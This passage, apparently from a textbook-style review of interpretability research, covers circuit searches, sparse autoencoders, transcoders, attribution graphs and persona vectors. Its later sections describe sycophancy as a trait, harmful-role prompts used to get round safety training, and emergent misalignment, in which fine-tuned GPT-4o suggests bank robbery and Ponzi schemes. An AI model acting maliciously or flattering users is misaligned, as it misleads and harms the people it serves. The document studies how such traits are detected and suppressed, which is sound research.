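Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for something similar in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to copy the target as the next word. In four versions of the task, each version took all its words from one frequency band in the training data, and the bands ranged from fairly rare to very common. A fifth version sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers ran the automated search of Conmy and colleagues three times for each version in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

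At first, the models seemed to use specialised circuits for rare and common words. In most of the models, rarer words produced larger circuits. Two circuits for the same frequency band also shared slightly more of their edges than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, shared edges made up 38.5% of the two circuits' combined edges within a band and 36.6% between bands.

If the edges found only for rare words were specialized for them, they should help much less with common words. To test this, the researchers started from the edges shared by all five versions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the frequency band where the search had found the added edges, and by 73 points on the other bands. The researchers use the term *phantom specialization* for circuits that look different but show no corresponding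 difference in what they do.

Edges that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. But the edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14% in the largest model. Redundancy would explain this difference. If two parts can do the same job, some searches may keep one and some the other, so neither appears in every circuit even though every circuit needs one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this likely but say their experiments do not prove that the model itself has several independent routes. Some of the variation comes from the search, since even repeated searches on the same band returned different edges.

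They also tested the models without relying on the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt with words from one frequency band into a prompt with words from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

### A check that the test can find real differences

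A test that never detected different mechanisms would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. The other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

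Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the full procedure on these six models. Two circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the procedure can detect separate mechanisms, at least when attention heads carry out one and MLP blocks the other.

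A smaller experiment on matching a verb to its subject ("is" or "are") gave results similar to those from the copying task. Circuits for nouns in different frequency bands had different edges, but edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as useful on the other bands.

These results cover one family of fairly small models, two simple tasks and differences in word frequency. The search treated each edge the same way at every position in the text, so it could have missed a model that uses the same edge at different positions for rare and common words. It also didn't look for differences between features inside a head or block. The two-rule task shows that the procedure can find a difference planted in a small network, but competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model might be harder to separate.

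Edges tested on their own band also had a small advantage of about two to three percentage points. It disappeared with zero ablation, so resampling might have caused it. But the circuits in the larger models could hardly do the task with zero ablation, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

### Which connections remain in the test

A faithfulness score also depends on what researchers count as part of the circuit. Suppose a search keeps only one of a head's 50 outgoing connections. In an *edge-level* evaluation, only that connection carries the head's original activity, while in a *source-level* evaluation all 50 do, because the search kept at least one of them. The source-level test is therefore easier to pass, and most circuit studies use something like it.

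Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference using the edges that appeared in all five versions of the copying task. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. Most of that 97% came from connections that the search had not selected, so a researcher who saw only the higher figure would wrongly think that the shared edges explained nearly all of the behaviour.

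The source-level score is still useful evidence that a certain set of heads and blocks is enough for the task, but it is much weaker evidence about which of them communicate with each other. A rule-like description usually needs both kinds of evidence, because in it one part computes something and a particular later part uses the result. The 85-point difference may be unusually large, because it comes from a deliberately incomplete set of edges in one task.

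### Judging mechanisms by transfer

These findings are compatible with Rai and colleagues' evidence that a model can use several mechanisms within one task. Both groups of researchers judged mechanisms mainly by whether circuits transfer. Changing the frequency of the copied words barely reduced transfer, while replacing names with labels in the indirect object task broke it. A model could easily use one mechanism for rare and common words and still need different ones for names and labels.

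The overlap between circuits would not have settled either question. In the largest Pythia model, circuits that shared only about 37% of their combined edges were largely interchangeable, yet some of the pairs that failed to transfer in Rai and colleagues' study overlapped more. The two studies used different models and search methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues' prompt-specific circuits should be interpreted more cautiously for the same reason. These circuits differ in the signals that pass between heads, which is more informative than a difference in edges, but Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody tested whether they transfer between groups of prompts.

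Transfer tests have limits too, because they also run each circuit with the rest of the model ablated. Context distortion could make a circuit fail on new prompts even if the model uses the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Successful transfer shows that a circuit can handle both, but if the model has redundant parts, it doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model normally uses. In the hedging example, a circuit made of any three of the ten parts would transfer perfectly to every prompt on which the model hedges, even though it leaves out the other seven.

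## What sparse features leave out

Heads, blocks and neurons can each do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers build their circuits from the directions in a learned dictionary, which they call features. A circuit made of features is often much easier to read, but it can only contain features that are in the dictionary, and those depend on how researchers train the dictionary.

### What the sparsity penalty rewards

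Write x for an activation vector, x̂ for a sparse autoencoder's version of it, and z₁, z₂ and so on for the strengths of the dictionary's directions, which are zero or positive. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions on every token, and nobody could interpret the result.

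To see what the penalty does, take λ = 0.5 and two contents, each with its own direction of length 1. Content A is the mention of a chemical element, which occurs on one token in 100 with a strength of 2. Content B is a slight leaning towards cautious wording, which is present on every token with a strength of 0.2. The table shows what each choice adds to the average loss per token:

| Content | Error if left out | Penalty if recorded in full |
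|---|---|---|
| A (rare and strong) | 2² / 100 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 2 / 100 = 0.01 |
| B (constant and weak) | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

Leaving out either content adds the same reconstruction error, but recording B adds ten times as much sparsity penalty as recording A. Including A therefore lowers the autoencoder's loss, while including B raises it. Recording B at part of its strength doesn't help either. The loss from recording a content of strength a as z is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The autoencoder therefore records A as 1.75 and drops anything that always stays below 0.25, however many tokens it appears on.

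An autoencoder also adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to every reconstruction without penalty. If B never varied, the bias could include it, and the reconstruction would be right even though no feature stood for B. If B varied a little from one conversation to the next, the bias could hold its average, but the penalty would still discourage the autoencoder from recording the variation. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths. This limit also discourages a feature for B, because that feature would take up one of the limited places on every token.

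The objective also gives little weight to very rare contents, because leaving them out hardly changes the average error. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, a measure called explained variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. A researcher who looked only at the explained variance would not have known that so many were missing.

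Real dictionaries contain some features that are active on a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these are accidents of training by removing the part of the activations they describe and training new autoencoders on the rest. Far fewer such features formed, which suggests the original ones reflected something in the model. Some track position in the text or parts of speech, and others affect how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token. So the penalty doesn't exclude everything that is always active. Content B is at risk because it is weak as well as constant. A tendency might be weak like this, or it might be strong along a single direction, as refusal seems to be.

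### One property, several features

The penalty can also distort the features a dictionary does include. A model might represent "US city" and "New York" along perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 whenever a text mentions New York. Using a separate feature for each adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the vector equally well with a strength of √2, which adds a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If the dictionary contains this combined feature, its "US city" feature may not activate when a text mentions New York.

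*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates *feature absorption* with a feature that responds to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A circuit for a sentence about New York would omit this "US city" feature, even if the model used the fact that New York is a US city to process the sentence.

In *feature splitting*, a dictionary divides a general property into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Features tended to become narrower as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary may make splitting worse while reducing reconstruction error. Broad habits seem especially easy to split. A dictionary might have one feature for cautious medical answers and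 another for cautious legal answers, but none for caution in general.

Other properties need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. As in the clock method for modular addition, each day is a point at some angle on the circle, which takes two coordinates to specify, and counting forward moves around the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers also has several dimensions.

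A dictionary can reproduce the weekday circle by giving each day its own feature, but a list of seven features doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. Researchers can recover the circle by studying the features together, which is roughly how they found it. Its exact shape is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with prompts that express doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Doubt is a good test because, on a ring, the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday already represents Tuesday.

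### Structure in the error

If a dictionary leaves out content B, then B remains in the error, x − x̂. Because B lies along a fixed direction in x, a linear formula can predict this part of the error from x, whereas it would do badly if the error were only random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They could predict about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders, and could predict the size of the error even better. Larger autoencoders also had trouble with mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The error therefore contains a good deal of structure.

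The predictable part became smaller in larger dictionaries, presumably because they had room for more features. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features didn't change. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, and the one trained on the unpredictable part found features that were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part might be noise or structure too dense for an autoencoder to describe.

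When the researchers put reconstructions back into the model, the unpredictable error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the error's size. Some of this error could come from the autoencoder assigning the wrong strengths to the right features. But better strengths reduced the error only very slightly, so this is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

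A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but a circuit also has to show how those contents affect later activations. This is difficult with autoencoder features because the MLP blocks between them are nonlinear. A *transcoder* avoids the problem by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

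Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer k is

ŷₖ = W₁→ₖ a₁ + W₂→ₖ a₂ + … + Wₖ→ₖ aₖ

Here aⱼ lists the strengths of the features in layer j, and Wⱼ→ₖ contains the vectors that those features write into layer k. Replacing every MLP block with its prediction gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had ten million features, and the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was at least 80% confident.

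In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still cite agreement of about 50%. Agreement can be far higher on narrow sets of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement on prompts designed to study how AI agents use memory.

The replacement model's errors build up across layers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it in two ways when they study a particular prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between each block's real output and its predicted output. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The resulting *local replacement model* matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

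After these changes, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as edges between features, tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

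In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. The researchers then went back to the original model, suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state.

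### What the graphs do not show

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

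Error nodes show how much of the computation is missing from a graph, but not what the missing part does. They have no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces an effect back to one has to stop there. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a score of about 80% on the same measure for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

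Sparse features leave out much more on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. If an MLP block made the model slightly more cautious in a way that no feature captured, that effect would also end up in an error node, mixed with everything else the dictionary had missed.

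Freezing attention also hides why attention heads attend where they do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the heads attended to it. A graph with frozen attention would miss part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects for the same reason. That circuit's S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so the graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not how it ruled out "John".

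The graphs also include only active features, although an explanation can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone who didn't already suspect the mechanism would have to look for the relevant features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

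### The right output from a different computation

A transcoder may also reproduce a block's output without working the way the block does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It uses the formula

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned this two-part rule for each number. Olah then made a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and outputs all three ones at once.

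The original network has no feature that memorises the repeated input. The transcoder learned one because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active features, and the correct method needs three for this input while the memorised answer needs only one. The two methods agree on the repeated input, but lowering its first number slightly lowers only the first output in the original network, whereas the memorising feature lowers all three. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the input.

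Olah reduced the problem by adding a training penalty for differences between the *Jacobians* of the network and the transcoder, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The memorising feature disappeared, though some other features became slightly distorted. Olah describes these results as very preliminary. He notes that autoencoders are safer in this respect, because they are meant to describe only what the activations contain, not how the model computes them.

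Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model's computation in more ways, because their features can write directly to later layers. For example, one layer of a model might check whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the next layer might check whether both are true. If each input is either 0 or 1, only four of the sixteen combinations give a "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could have one early feature for each of these four combinations, with each feature writing the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder's output would always be correct, but its graph would show one step where the model takes two.

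*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean model and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If an active feature writes a vector of length 1 in one layer and another of the same length in a later layer, the combined length rises from 1 to only √2 (about 1.41). Using a separate feature in the later layer would add 1, for a total of 2. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

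In a similar case, Ameisen and colleagues compared their own graphs of a model naming the country that goes with Copenhagen. Single-layer transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph didn't. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph hides a computation spread over many layers. When the researchers made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

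*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines which transcoder features correspond to something in the original model, using 13 single-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the late layers, roughly half of the feature activity came from features that were close copies of individual MLP neurons.

The other features were harder to connect to the model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, about 22,000 features appeared in both, and about half of these were neuron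 copies.

This doesn't prove that the remaining features are meaningless, because a Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes. The transcoders also detected particular two-word phrases better than single neurons did. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases separately.

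### Random dictionaries and simple probes

A dictionary whose features are easy to name may still not describe the model well. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders that could learn very little about directions. In one version, every direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third froze the part of the autoencoder that determines when each feature is active.

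These restricted autoencoders scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones on real activations. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. When researchers used single features to detect known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on a test of editing facts in the model, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

The best results came mainly from the version whose directions could move, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows considerable movement. When the directions stayed completely random, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was around 0.6. A dictionary therefore does learn something from training, but the usual scores don't show clearly how much. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these scores, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

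A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study in which autoencoder features did no better than logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, on 113 classification tasks. A probe doesn't have to describe everything in the activations with a few features, so it could detect content B even though the autoencoder would drop it. But a researcher has to suspect that B exists and collect labelled examples before training the probe.

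### What an incomplete dictionary can establish

Dictionaries are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", that were active before the model began the second line. They had expected it to choose each rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing these features or adding others in the original model changed how the line ended. A probe could have found the planned words too, but only if someone had thought to look for them before the second line began.

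Lindsey and colleagues offer their case studies as existence proofs, and as Smith argued, existence proofs don't require a complete catalogue of features. In the Texas experiment, the researchers tested their claim about an intermediate step on the original model, so the result supports that claim regardless of what the error nodes contain.

Unexplained variance may also exaggerate how much a dictionary misses. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement for the MLP blocks from only the most active neurons and a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of the variation that transcoders reproduce therefore seems to matter little for predicting the next token. But this result is an average over many tokens, so we can learn little from it about contents that matter only occasionally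 or that have a small effect over a long conversation.

A missing feature is harder to interpret than one that is present. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features. The attribution graphs can't show which.

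## Habits, defaults and character traits

A circuit search needs a behaviour that researchers can score on a single prompt. In the indirect object task, "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong, so they can score the model by the difference between the two names' logits. They can't score a single answer in this way to find out whether a model hedges too much, flatters its users or writes Python when the user hasn't chosen a language. A cautious answer to any one question may be sensible. Researchers can detect the tendency only by looking at how often it appears across many answers, much as an observer would need to watch many games to notice that Dennett's chess program brings its queen out early.

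### Why a search can pass over a tendency

The effect on any one choice can be tiny. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin an answer with or without a caveat, and a tendency adds 0.05 to the log-odds of the caveat. (With two options, the log-odds is the logit of one minus the logit of the other.) The probability of a caveat then rises from 50% to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)) = 51.2%

If a model is equally likely to add a caveat or leave it out, a shift of 0.05 in the logit difference towards adding one produces about 12,500 extra caveats over a million such choices. Nobody reading the answers would notice the change. The shift is also only 1.4% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task, which was 3.56. A search that stops at 80% faithfulness could therefore drop every component that contributes to a shift of this size. If a hundred components share the shift equally,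 each adds 0.0005.

Researchers also need a corrupted prompt that lacks whatever drives the behaviour. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition that matters in the indirect object task, but no obvious edit to a question about back pain removes a general habit of hedging. If the habit is equally active on both prompts, the components behind it all get attribution scores of zero, because the scores depend on how much a component's activity differs between the prompts. Exact patching finds nothing either, because it replaces each value with an identical one.

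Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, so a habit that is equally active on all of them would survive even if researchers ablated every component that produces it. Zero ablation would remove the habit, but also much else.

### Code models and Python

Code models usually write Python if the user doesn't name a language, probably because Python is so common in their training data. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity et al., 2026) looked for a circuit, a small group of components, that carries this default. The study covered five base models, trained only to predict text and code, and their five instruction-tuned versions, which had further training in following requests. The alternatives to Python were Rust, C# and PHP. Each combination of a model and a language is one setting.

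To get paired prompts and a clear answer, the researchers added a tag. Each prompt in their main set contains a comment naming a programming language, a short function in that language and then the same comment again. The next token should open a new function, with "def" in Python or "fn" in Rust. The paired prompt does the same thing in the other language. Their measure of preference is

Δ = P(tokens typical of the other language) − P(tokens typical of Python)

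Δ runs from −1, when the model is certain to continue in Python, to 1. The *separation* is Δ on the other language's prompt minus Δ on the Python prompt. For CodeLlama-7B and Rust, Δ was 0.818 on the Rust prompt and −0.693 on the Python prompt, a separation of 1.511. The base models' separation averaged about 1.6, and the instruction-tuned version had a larger separation than its base model in all 15 comparisons.

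The researchers first mean-ablated each attention head and MLP block on the other language's prompt and kept the components whose ablation lowered Δ most, up to a fixed number. They then copied the activity of these components from the other language's prompt into the Python prompt, adding one component at a time until the circuit had 90% of the effect of the whole set. They counted a circuit as a success only if it moved Δ towards the other language significantly more than random sets of the same size did.

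| Prompts | Models | Components allowed | Successful settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | Base | 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Tagged | Base | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| Tagged | Instruction-tuned | 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Natural code | Base | 12 | 0 of 10 |

A researcher who allowed 12 components would probably conclude that the preference isn't localised, while one who allowed 40 would conclude that it sometimes is. Two of the six successful circuits moved Δ a long way, by 0.61 and 1.25. The other four moved it by between 0.018 and 0.066, less than 5% of the separation, so a circuit can beat random components without accounting for much of the preference. The search succeeded with both limits in only one setting, and the circuits were at different depths in different models.

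The largest effect among the base models came from a circuit of only four components in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, three MLP blocks and one attention head. The search limited to 12 components missed it, probably because at least one of the four had ranked too low when the researchers ablated components one at a time, as redundant components often do.

The circuits also gave poor control over which programming language the model favoured. Copying their activity made the model favour the other language on the Python prompt in 2 of 45 tagged settings. Steering made a token of the other language the most likely next token in 9 of 45, but six of those nine needed at least twice the natural difference in activity between the two prompts. Strong steering tended to make the output repetitive, and in one model it inserted C# syntax into answers to unrelated requests.

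Five results were significant in the wrong direction. For example, copying C# activity made CodeLlama-7B favour Python even more. In all five cases, the search had found no compact circuit and returned every candidate. In CodeLlama-7B, Kumar and colleagues trace much of the damage to four or five late components, whose activity suited the middle of a C# function but disrupted the model when it appeared just after a Python tag.

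When the researchers used pairs of naturally occurring programs, the separation fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01. These prompts end wherever the paired programs happen to end, and at most of those points the next token is unlikely to be a keyword of either language. The measure would therefore detect almost nothing even if the models had a preference.

A more serious problem is that the main measure is taken right after a language tag. A model that only follows tags will have a strongly negative Δ after a Python tag, whether or not it favours Python when there is no tag. The figure of 1.6 therefore partly measures tag-following. To check for a default, the researchers gave the base models ten untagged requests, such as "Write a function that adds two numbers." Δ leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, but usually only slightly. In the CodeLlama and DeepSeek models, those leanings were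 between −0.01 and −0.07. The Qwen models had a clearer default, between about −0.2 and −0.4. These figures may understate the default because they cover only the first token after the request, when a model might be starting a blank line or an introduction.

The tag gave the researchers the paired prompts they needed, but it also replaced the default with something much closer to a rule. Because the circuit searches didn't use the untagged requests, they mostly looked for the components that carry out an instruction about which language to use. It is still unknown whether a few components determine the language when there is no instruction.

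### Traits as directions

Researchers have had more success with directions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Their method gets its pairs by changing the model's instructions and keeping the questions the same. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

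1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to show its opposite.
2. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that follow the instruction.
3. The researchers average the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract one average from the other.

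Steering with the resulting vector should strengthen the trait, and subtracting the vector should weaken it.

Averaging over many tokens can reveal a trait that has only a small effect on each one. Suppose a trait shifts the activity along some direction by 0.2 on every token, while differences in topic and wording make that activity vary by about 2. The shift is too small to detect on a single token. In an average over 10,000 tokens, the variation shrinks to roughly 2/√10,000 = 0.02 if the tokens vary independently, but the shift is still 0.2. A sparse autoencoder might drop this shift because it is weak and always present.

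Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 points in the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of this training, except for humour, which took much longer and had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from these early stages also steered the finished chat model. This suggests that developers' later training adjusts how strongly a model shows a trait more than it creates the trait.

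The early vectors differed considerably from the later ones, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector from the end of initial training (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait produced vectors that all steered the model successfully but brought out different aspects of the trait. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that any one direction is the model's representation of the trait.

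In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study the default character of chat models, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered 240 questions in the style of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The researchers averaged the models' activity for each role and looked for the main directions along which these averages differed. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

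The *assistant axis* is the average activity of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. One model, playing an economist, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Models also drifted away from the assistant without steering during long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but hardly at all when they helped with code.

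To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ on the activity along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the activity along it is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the activity up to 5. Activity already above the floor doesn't change. Applying this floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models the researchers tested, on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a harmful role. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

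So a broad default can have a simple form that researchers can find and use, but the axis captures only part of the default. A model's position on the axis was moderately correlated with how often it gave harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. The floor was useful only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once, and it worked best on 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in the other.

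### Reading a trait, causing it and locating its weights

When researchers report that they have found a trait in a model, they may be answering any of three questions:

- Can someone read how strongly the trait is present from the activity along a direction?
- Does activity along that direction cause the trait?
- Do a small number of the model's weights produce that activity?

A direction in a model's activations can predict a trait without causing it. If a model hedges mostly on medical questions, a direction that represents medicine will predict hedging quite well. But adding that direction while the model answers a question about cooking might bring up food poisoning without making the model more cautious. Steering tests whether a direction can cause a trait, but it shows only the effect of adding the direction artificially. The model might normally produce the trait in another way, as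 the early persona vectors suggest.

Neither result shows where the activity comes from. Suppose a trait has the direction v, and 1,000 components each add 0.001v to the residual stream. Their sum is v, so researchers can read the trait from one direction and remove it by subtracting one vector. But ablating any ten components leaves 99% of the trait in place. A search for a small circuit would fail because the trait is distributed across the weights of all 1,000 components.

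We can expect training to produce traits like this because it adjusts each component according to how changes in its output would affect the model's errors. All components add to the same stream, so if more activity along v would reduce those errors, training will tend to push many components to write a little more of it.

A single MLP block could make a model flatter its users by writing one vector in conversations about poetry, another in conversations about business plans, and so on. The weights would be in one place, but no single direction would represent flattery. Researchers looking for a persona vector would find an average of these vectors, which might work poorly in any one kind of conversation.

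### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training (*fine-tuning*) on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, is useful for studying traits because researchers can compare the same model before and after it acquires one.

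In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one of the model's middle layers. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then studied the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

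The strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, so the tendency was detectable in the models' activations before it showed in their answers.

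Soligo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with other models. They found that models fine-tuned on different data developed similar directions for misalignment, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

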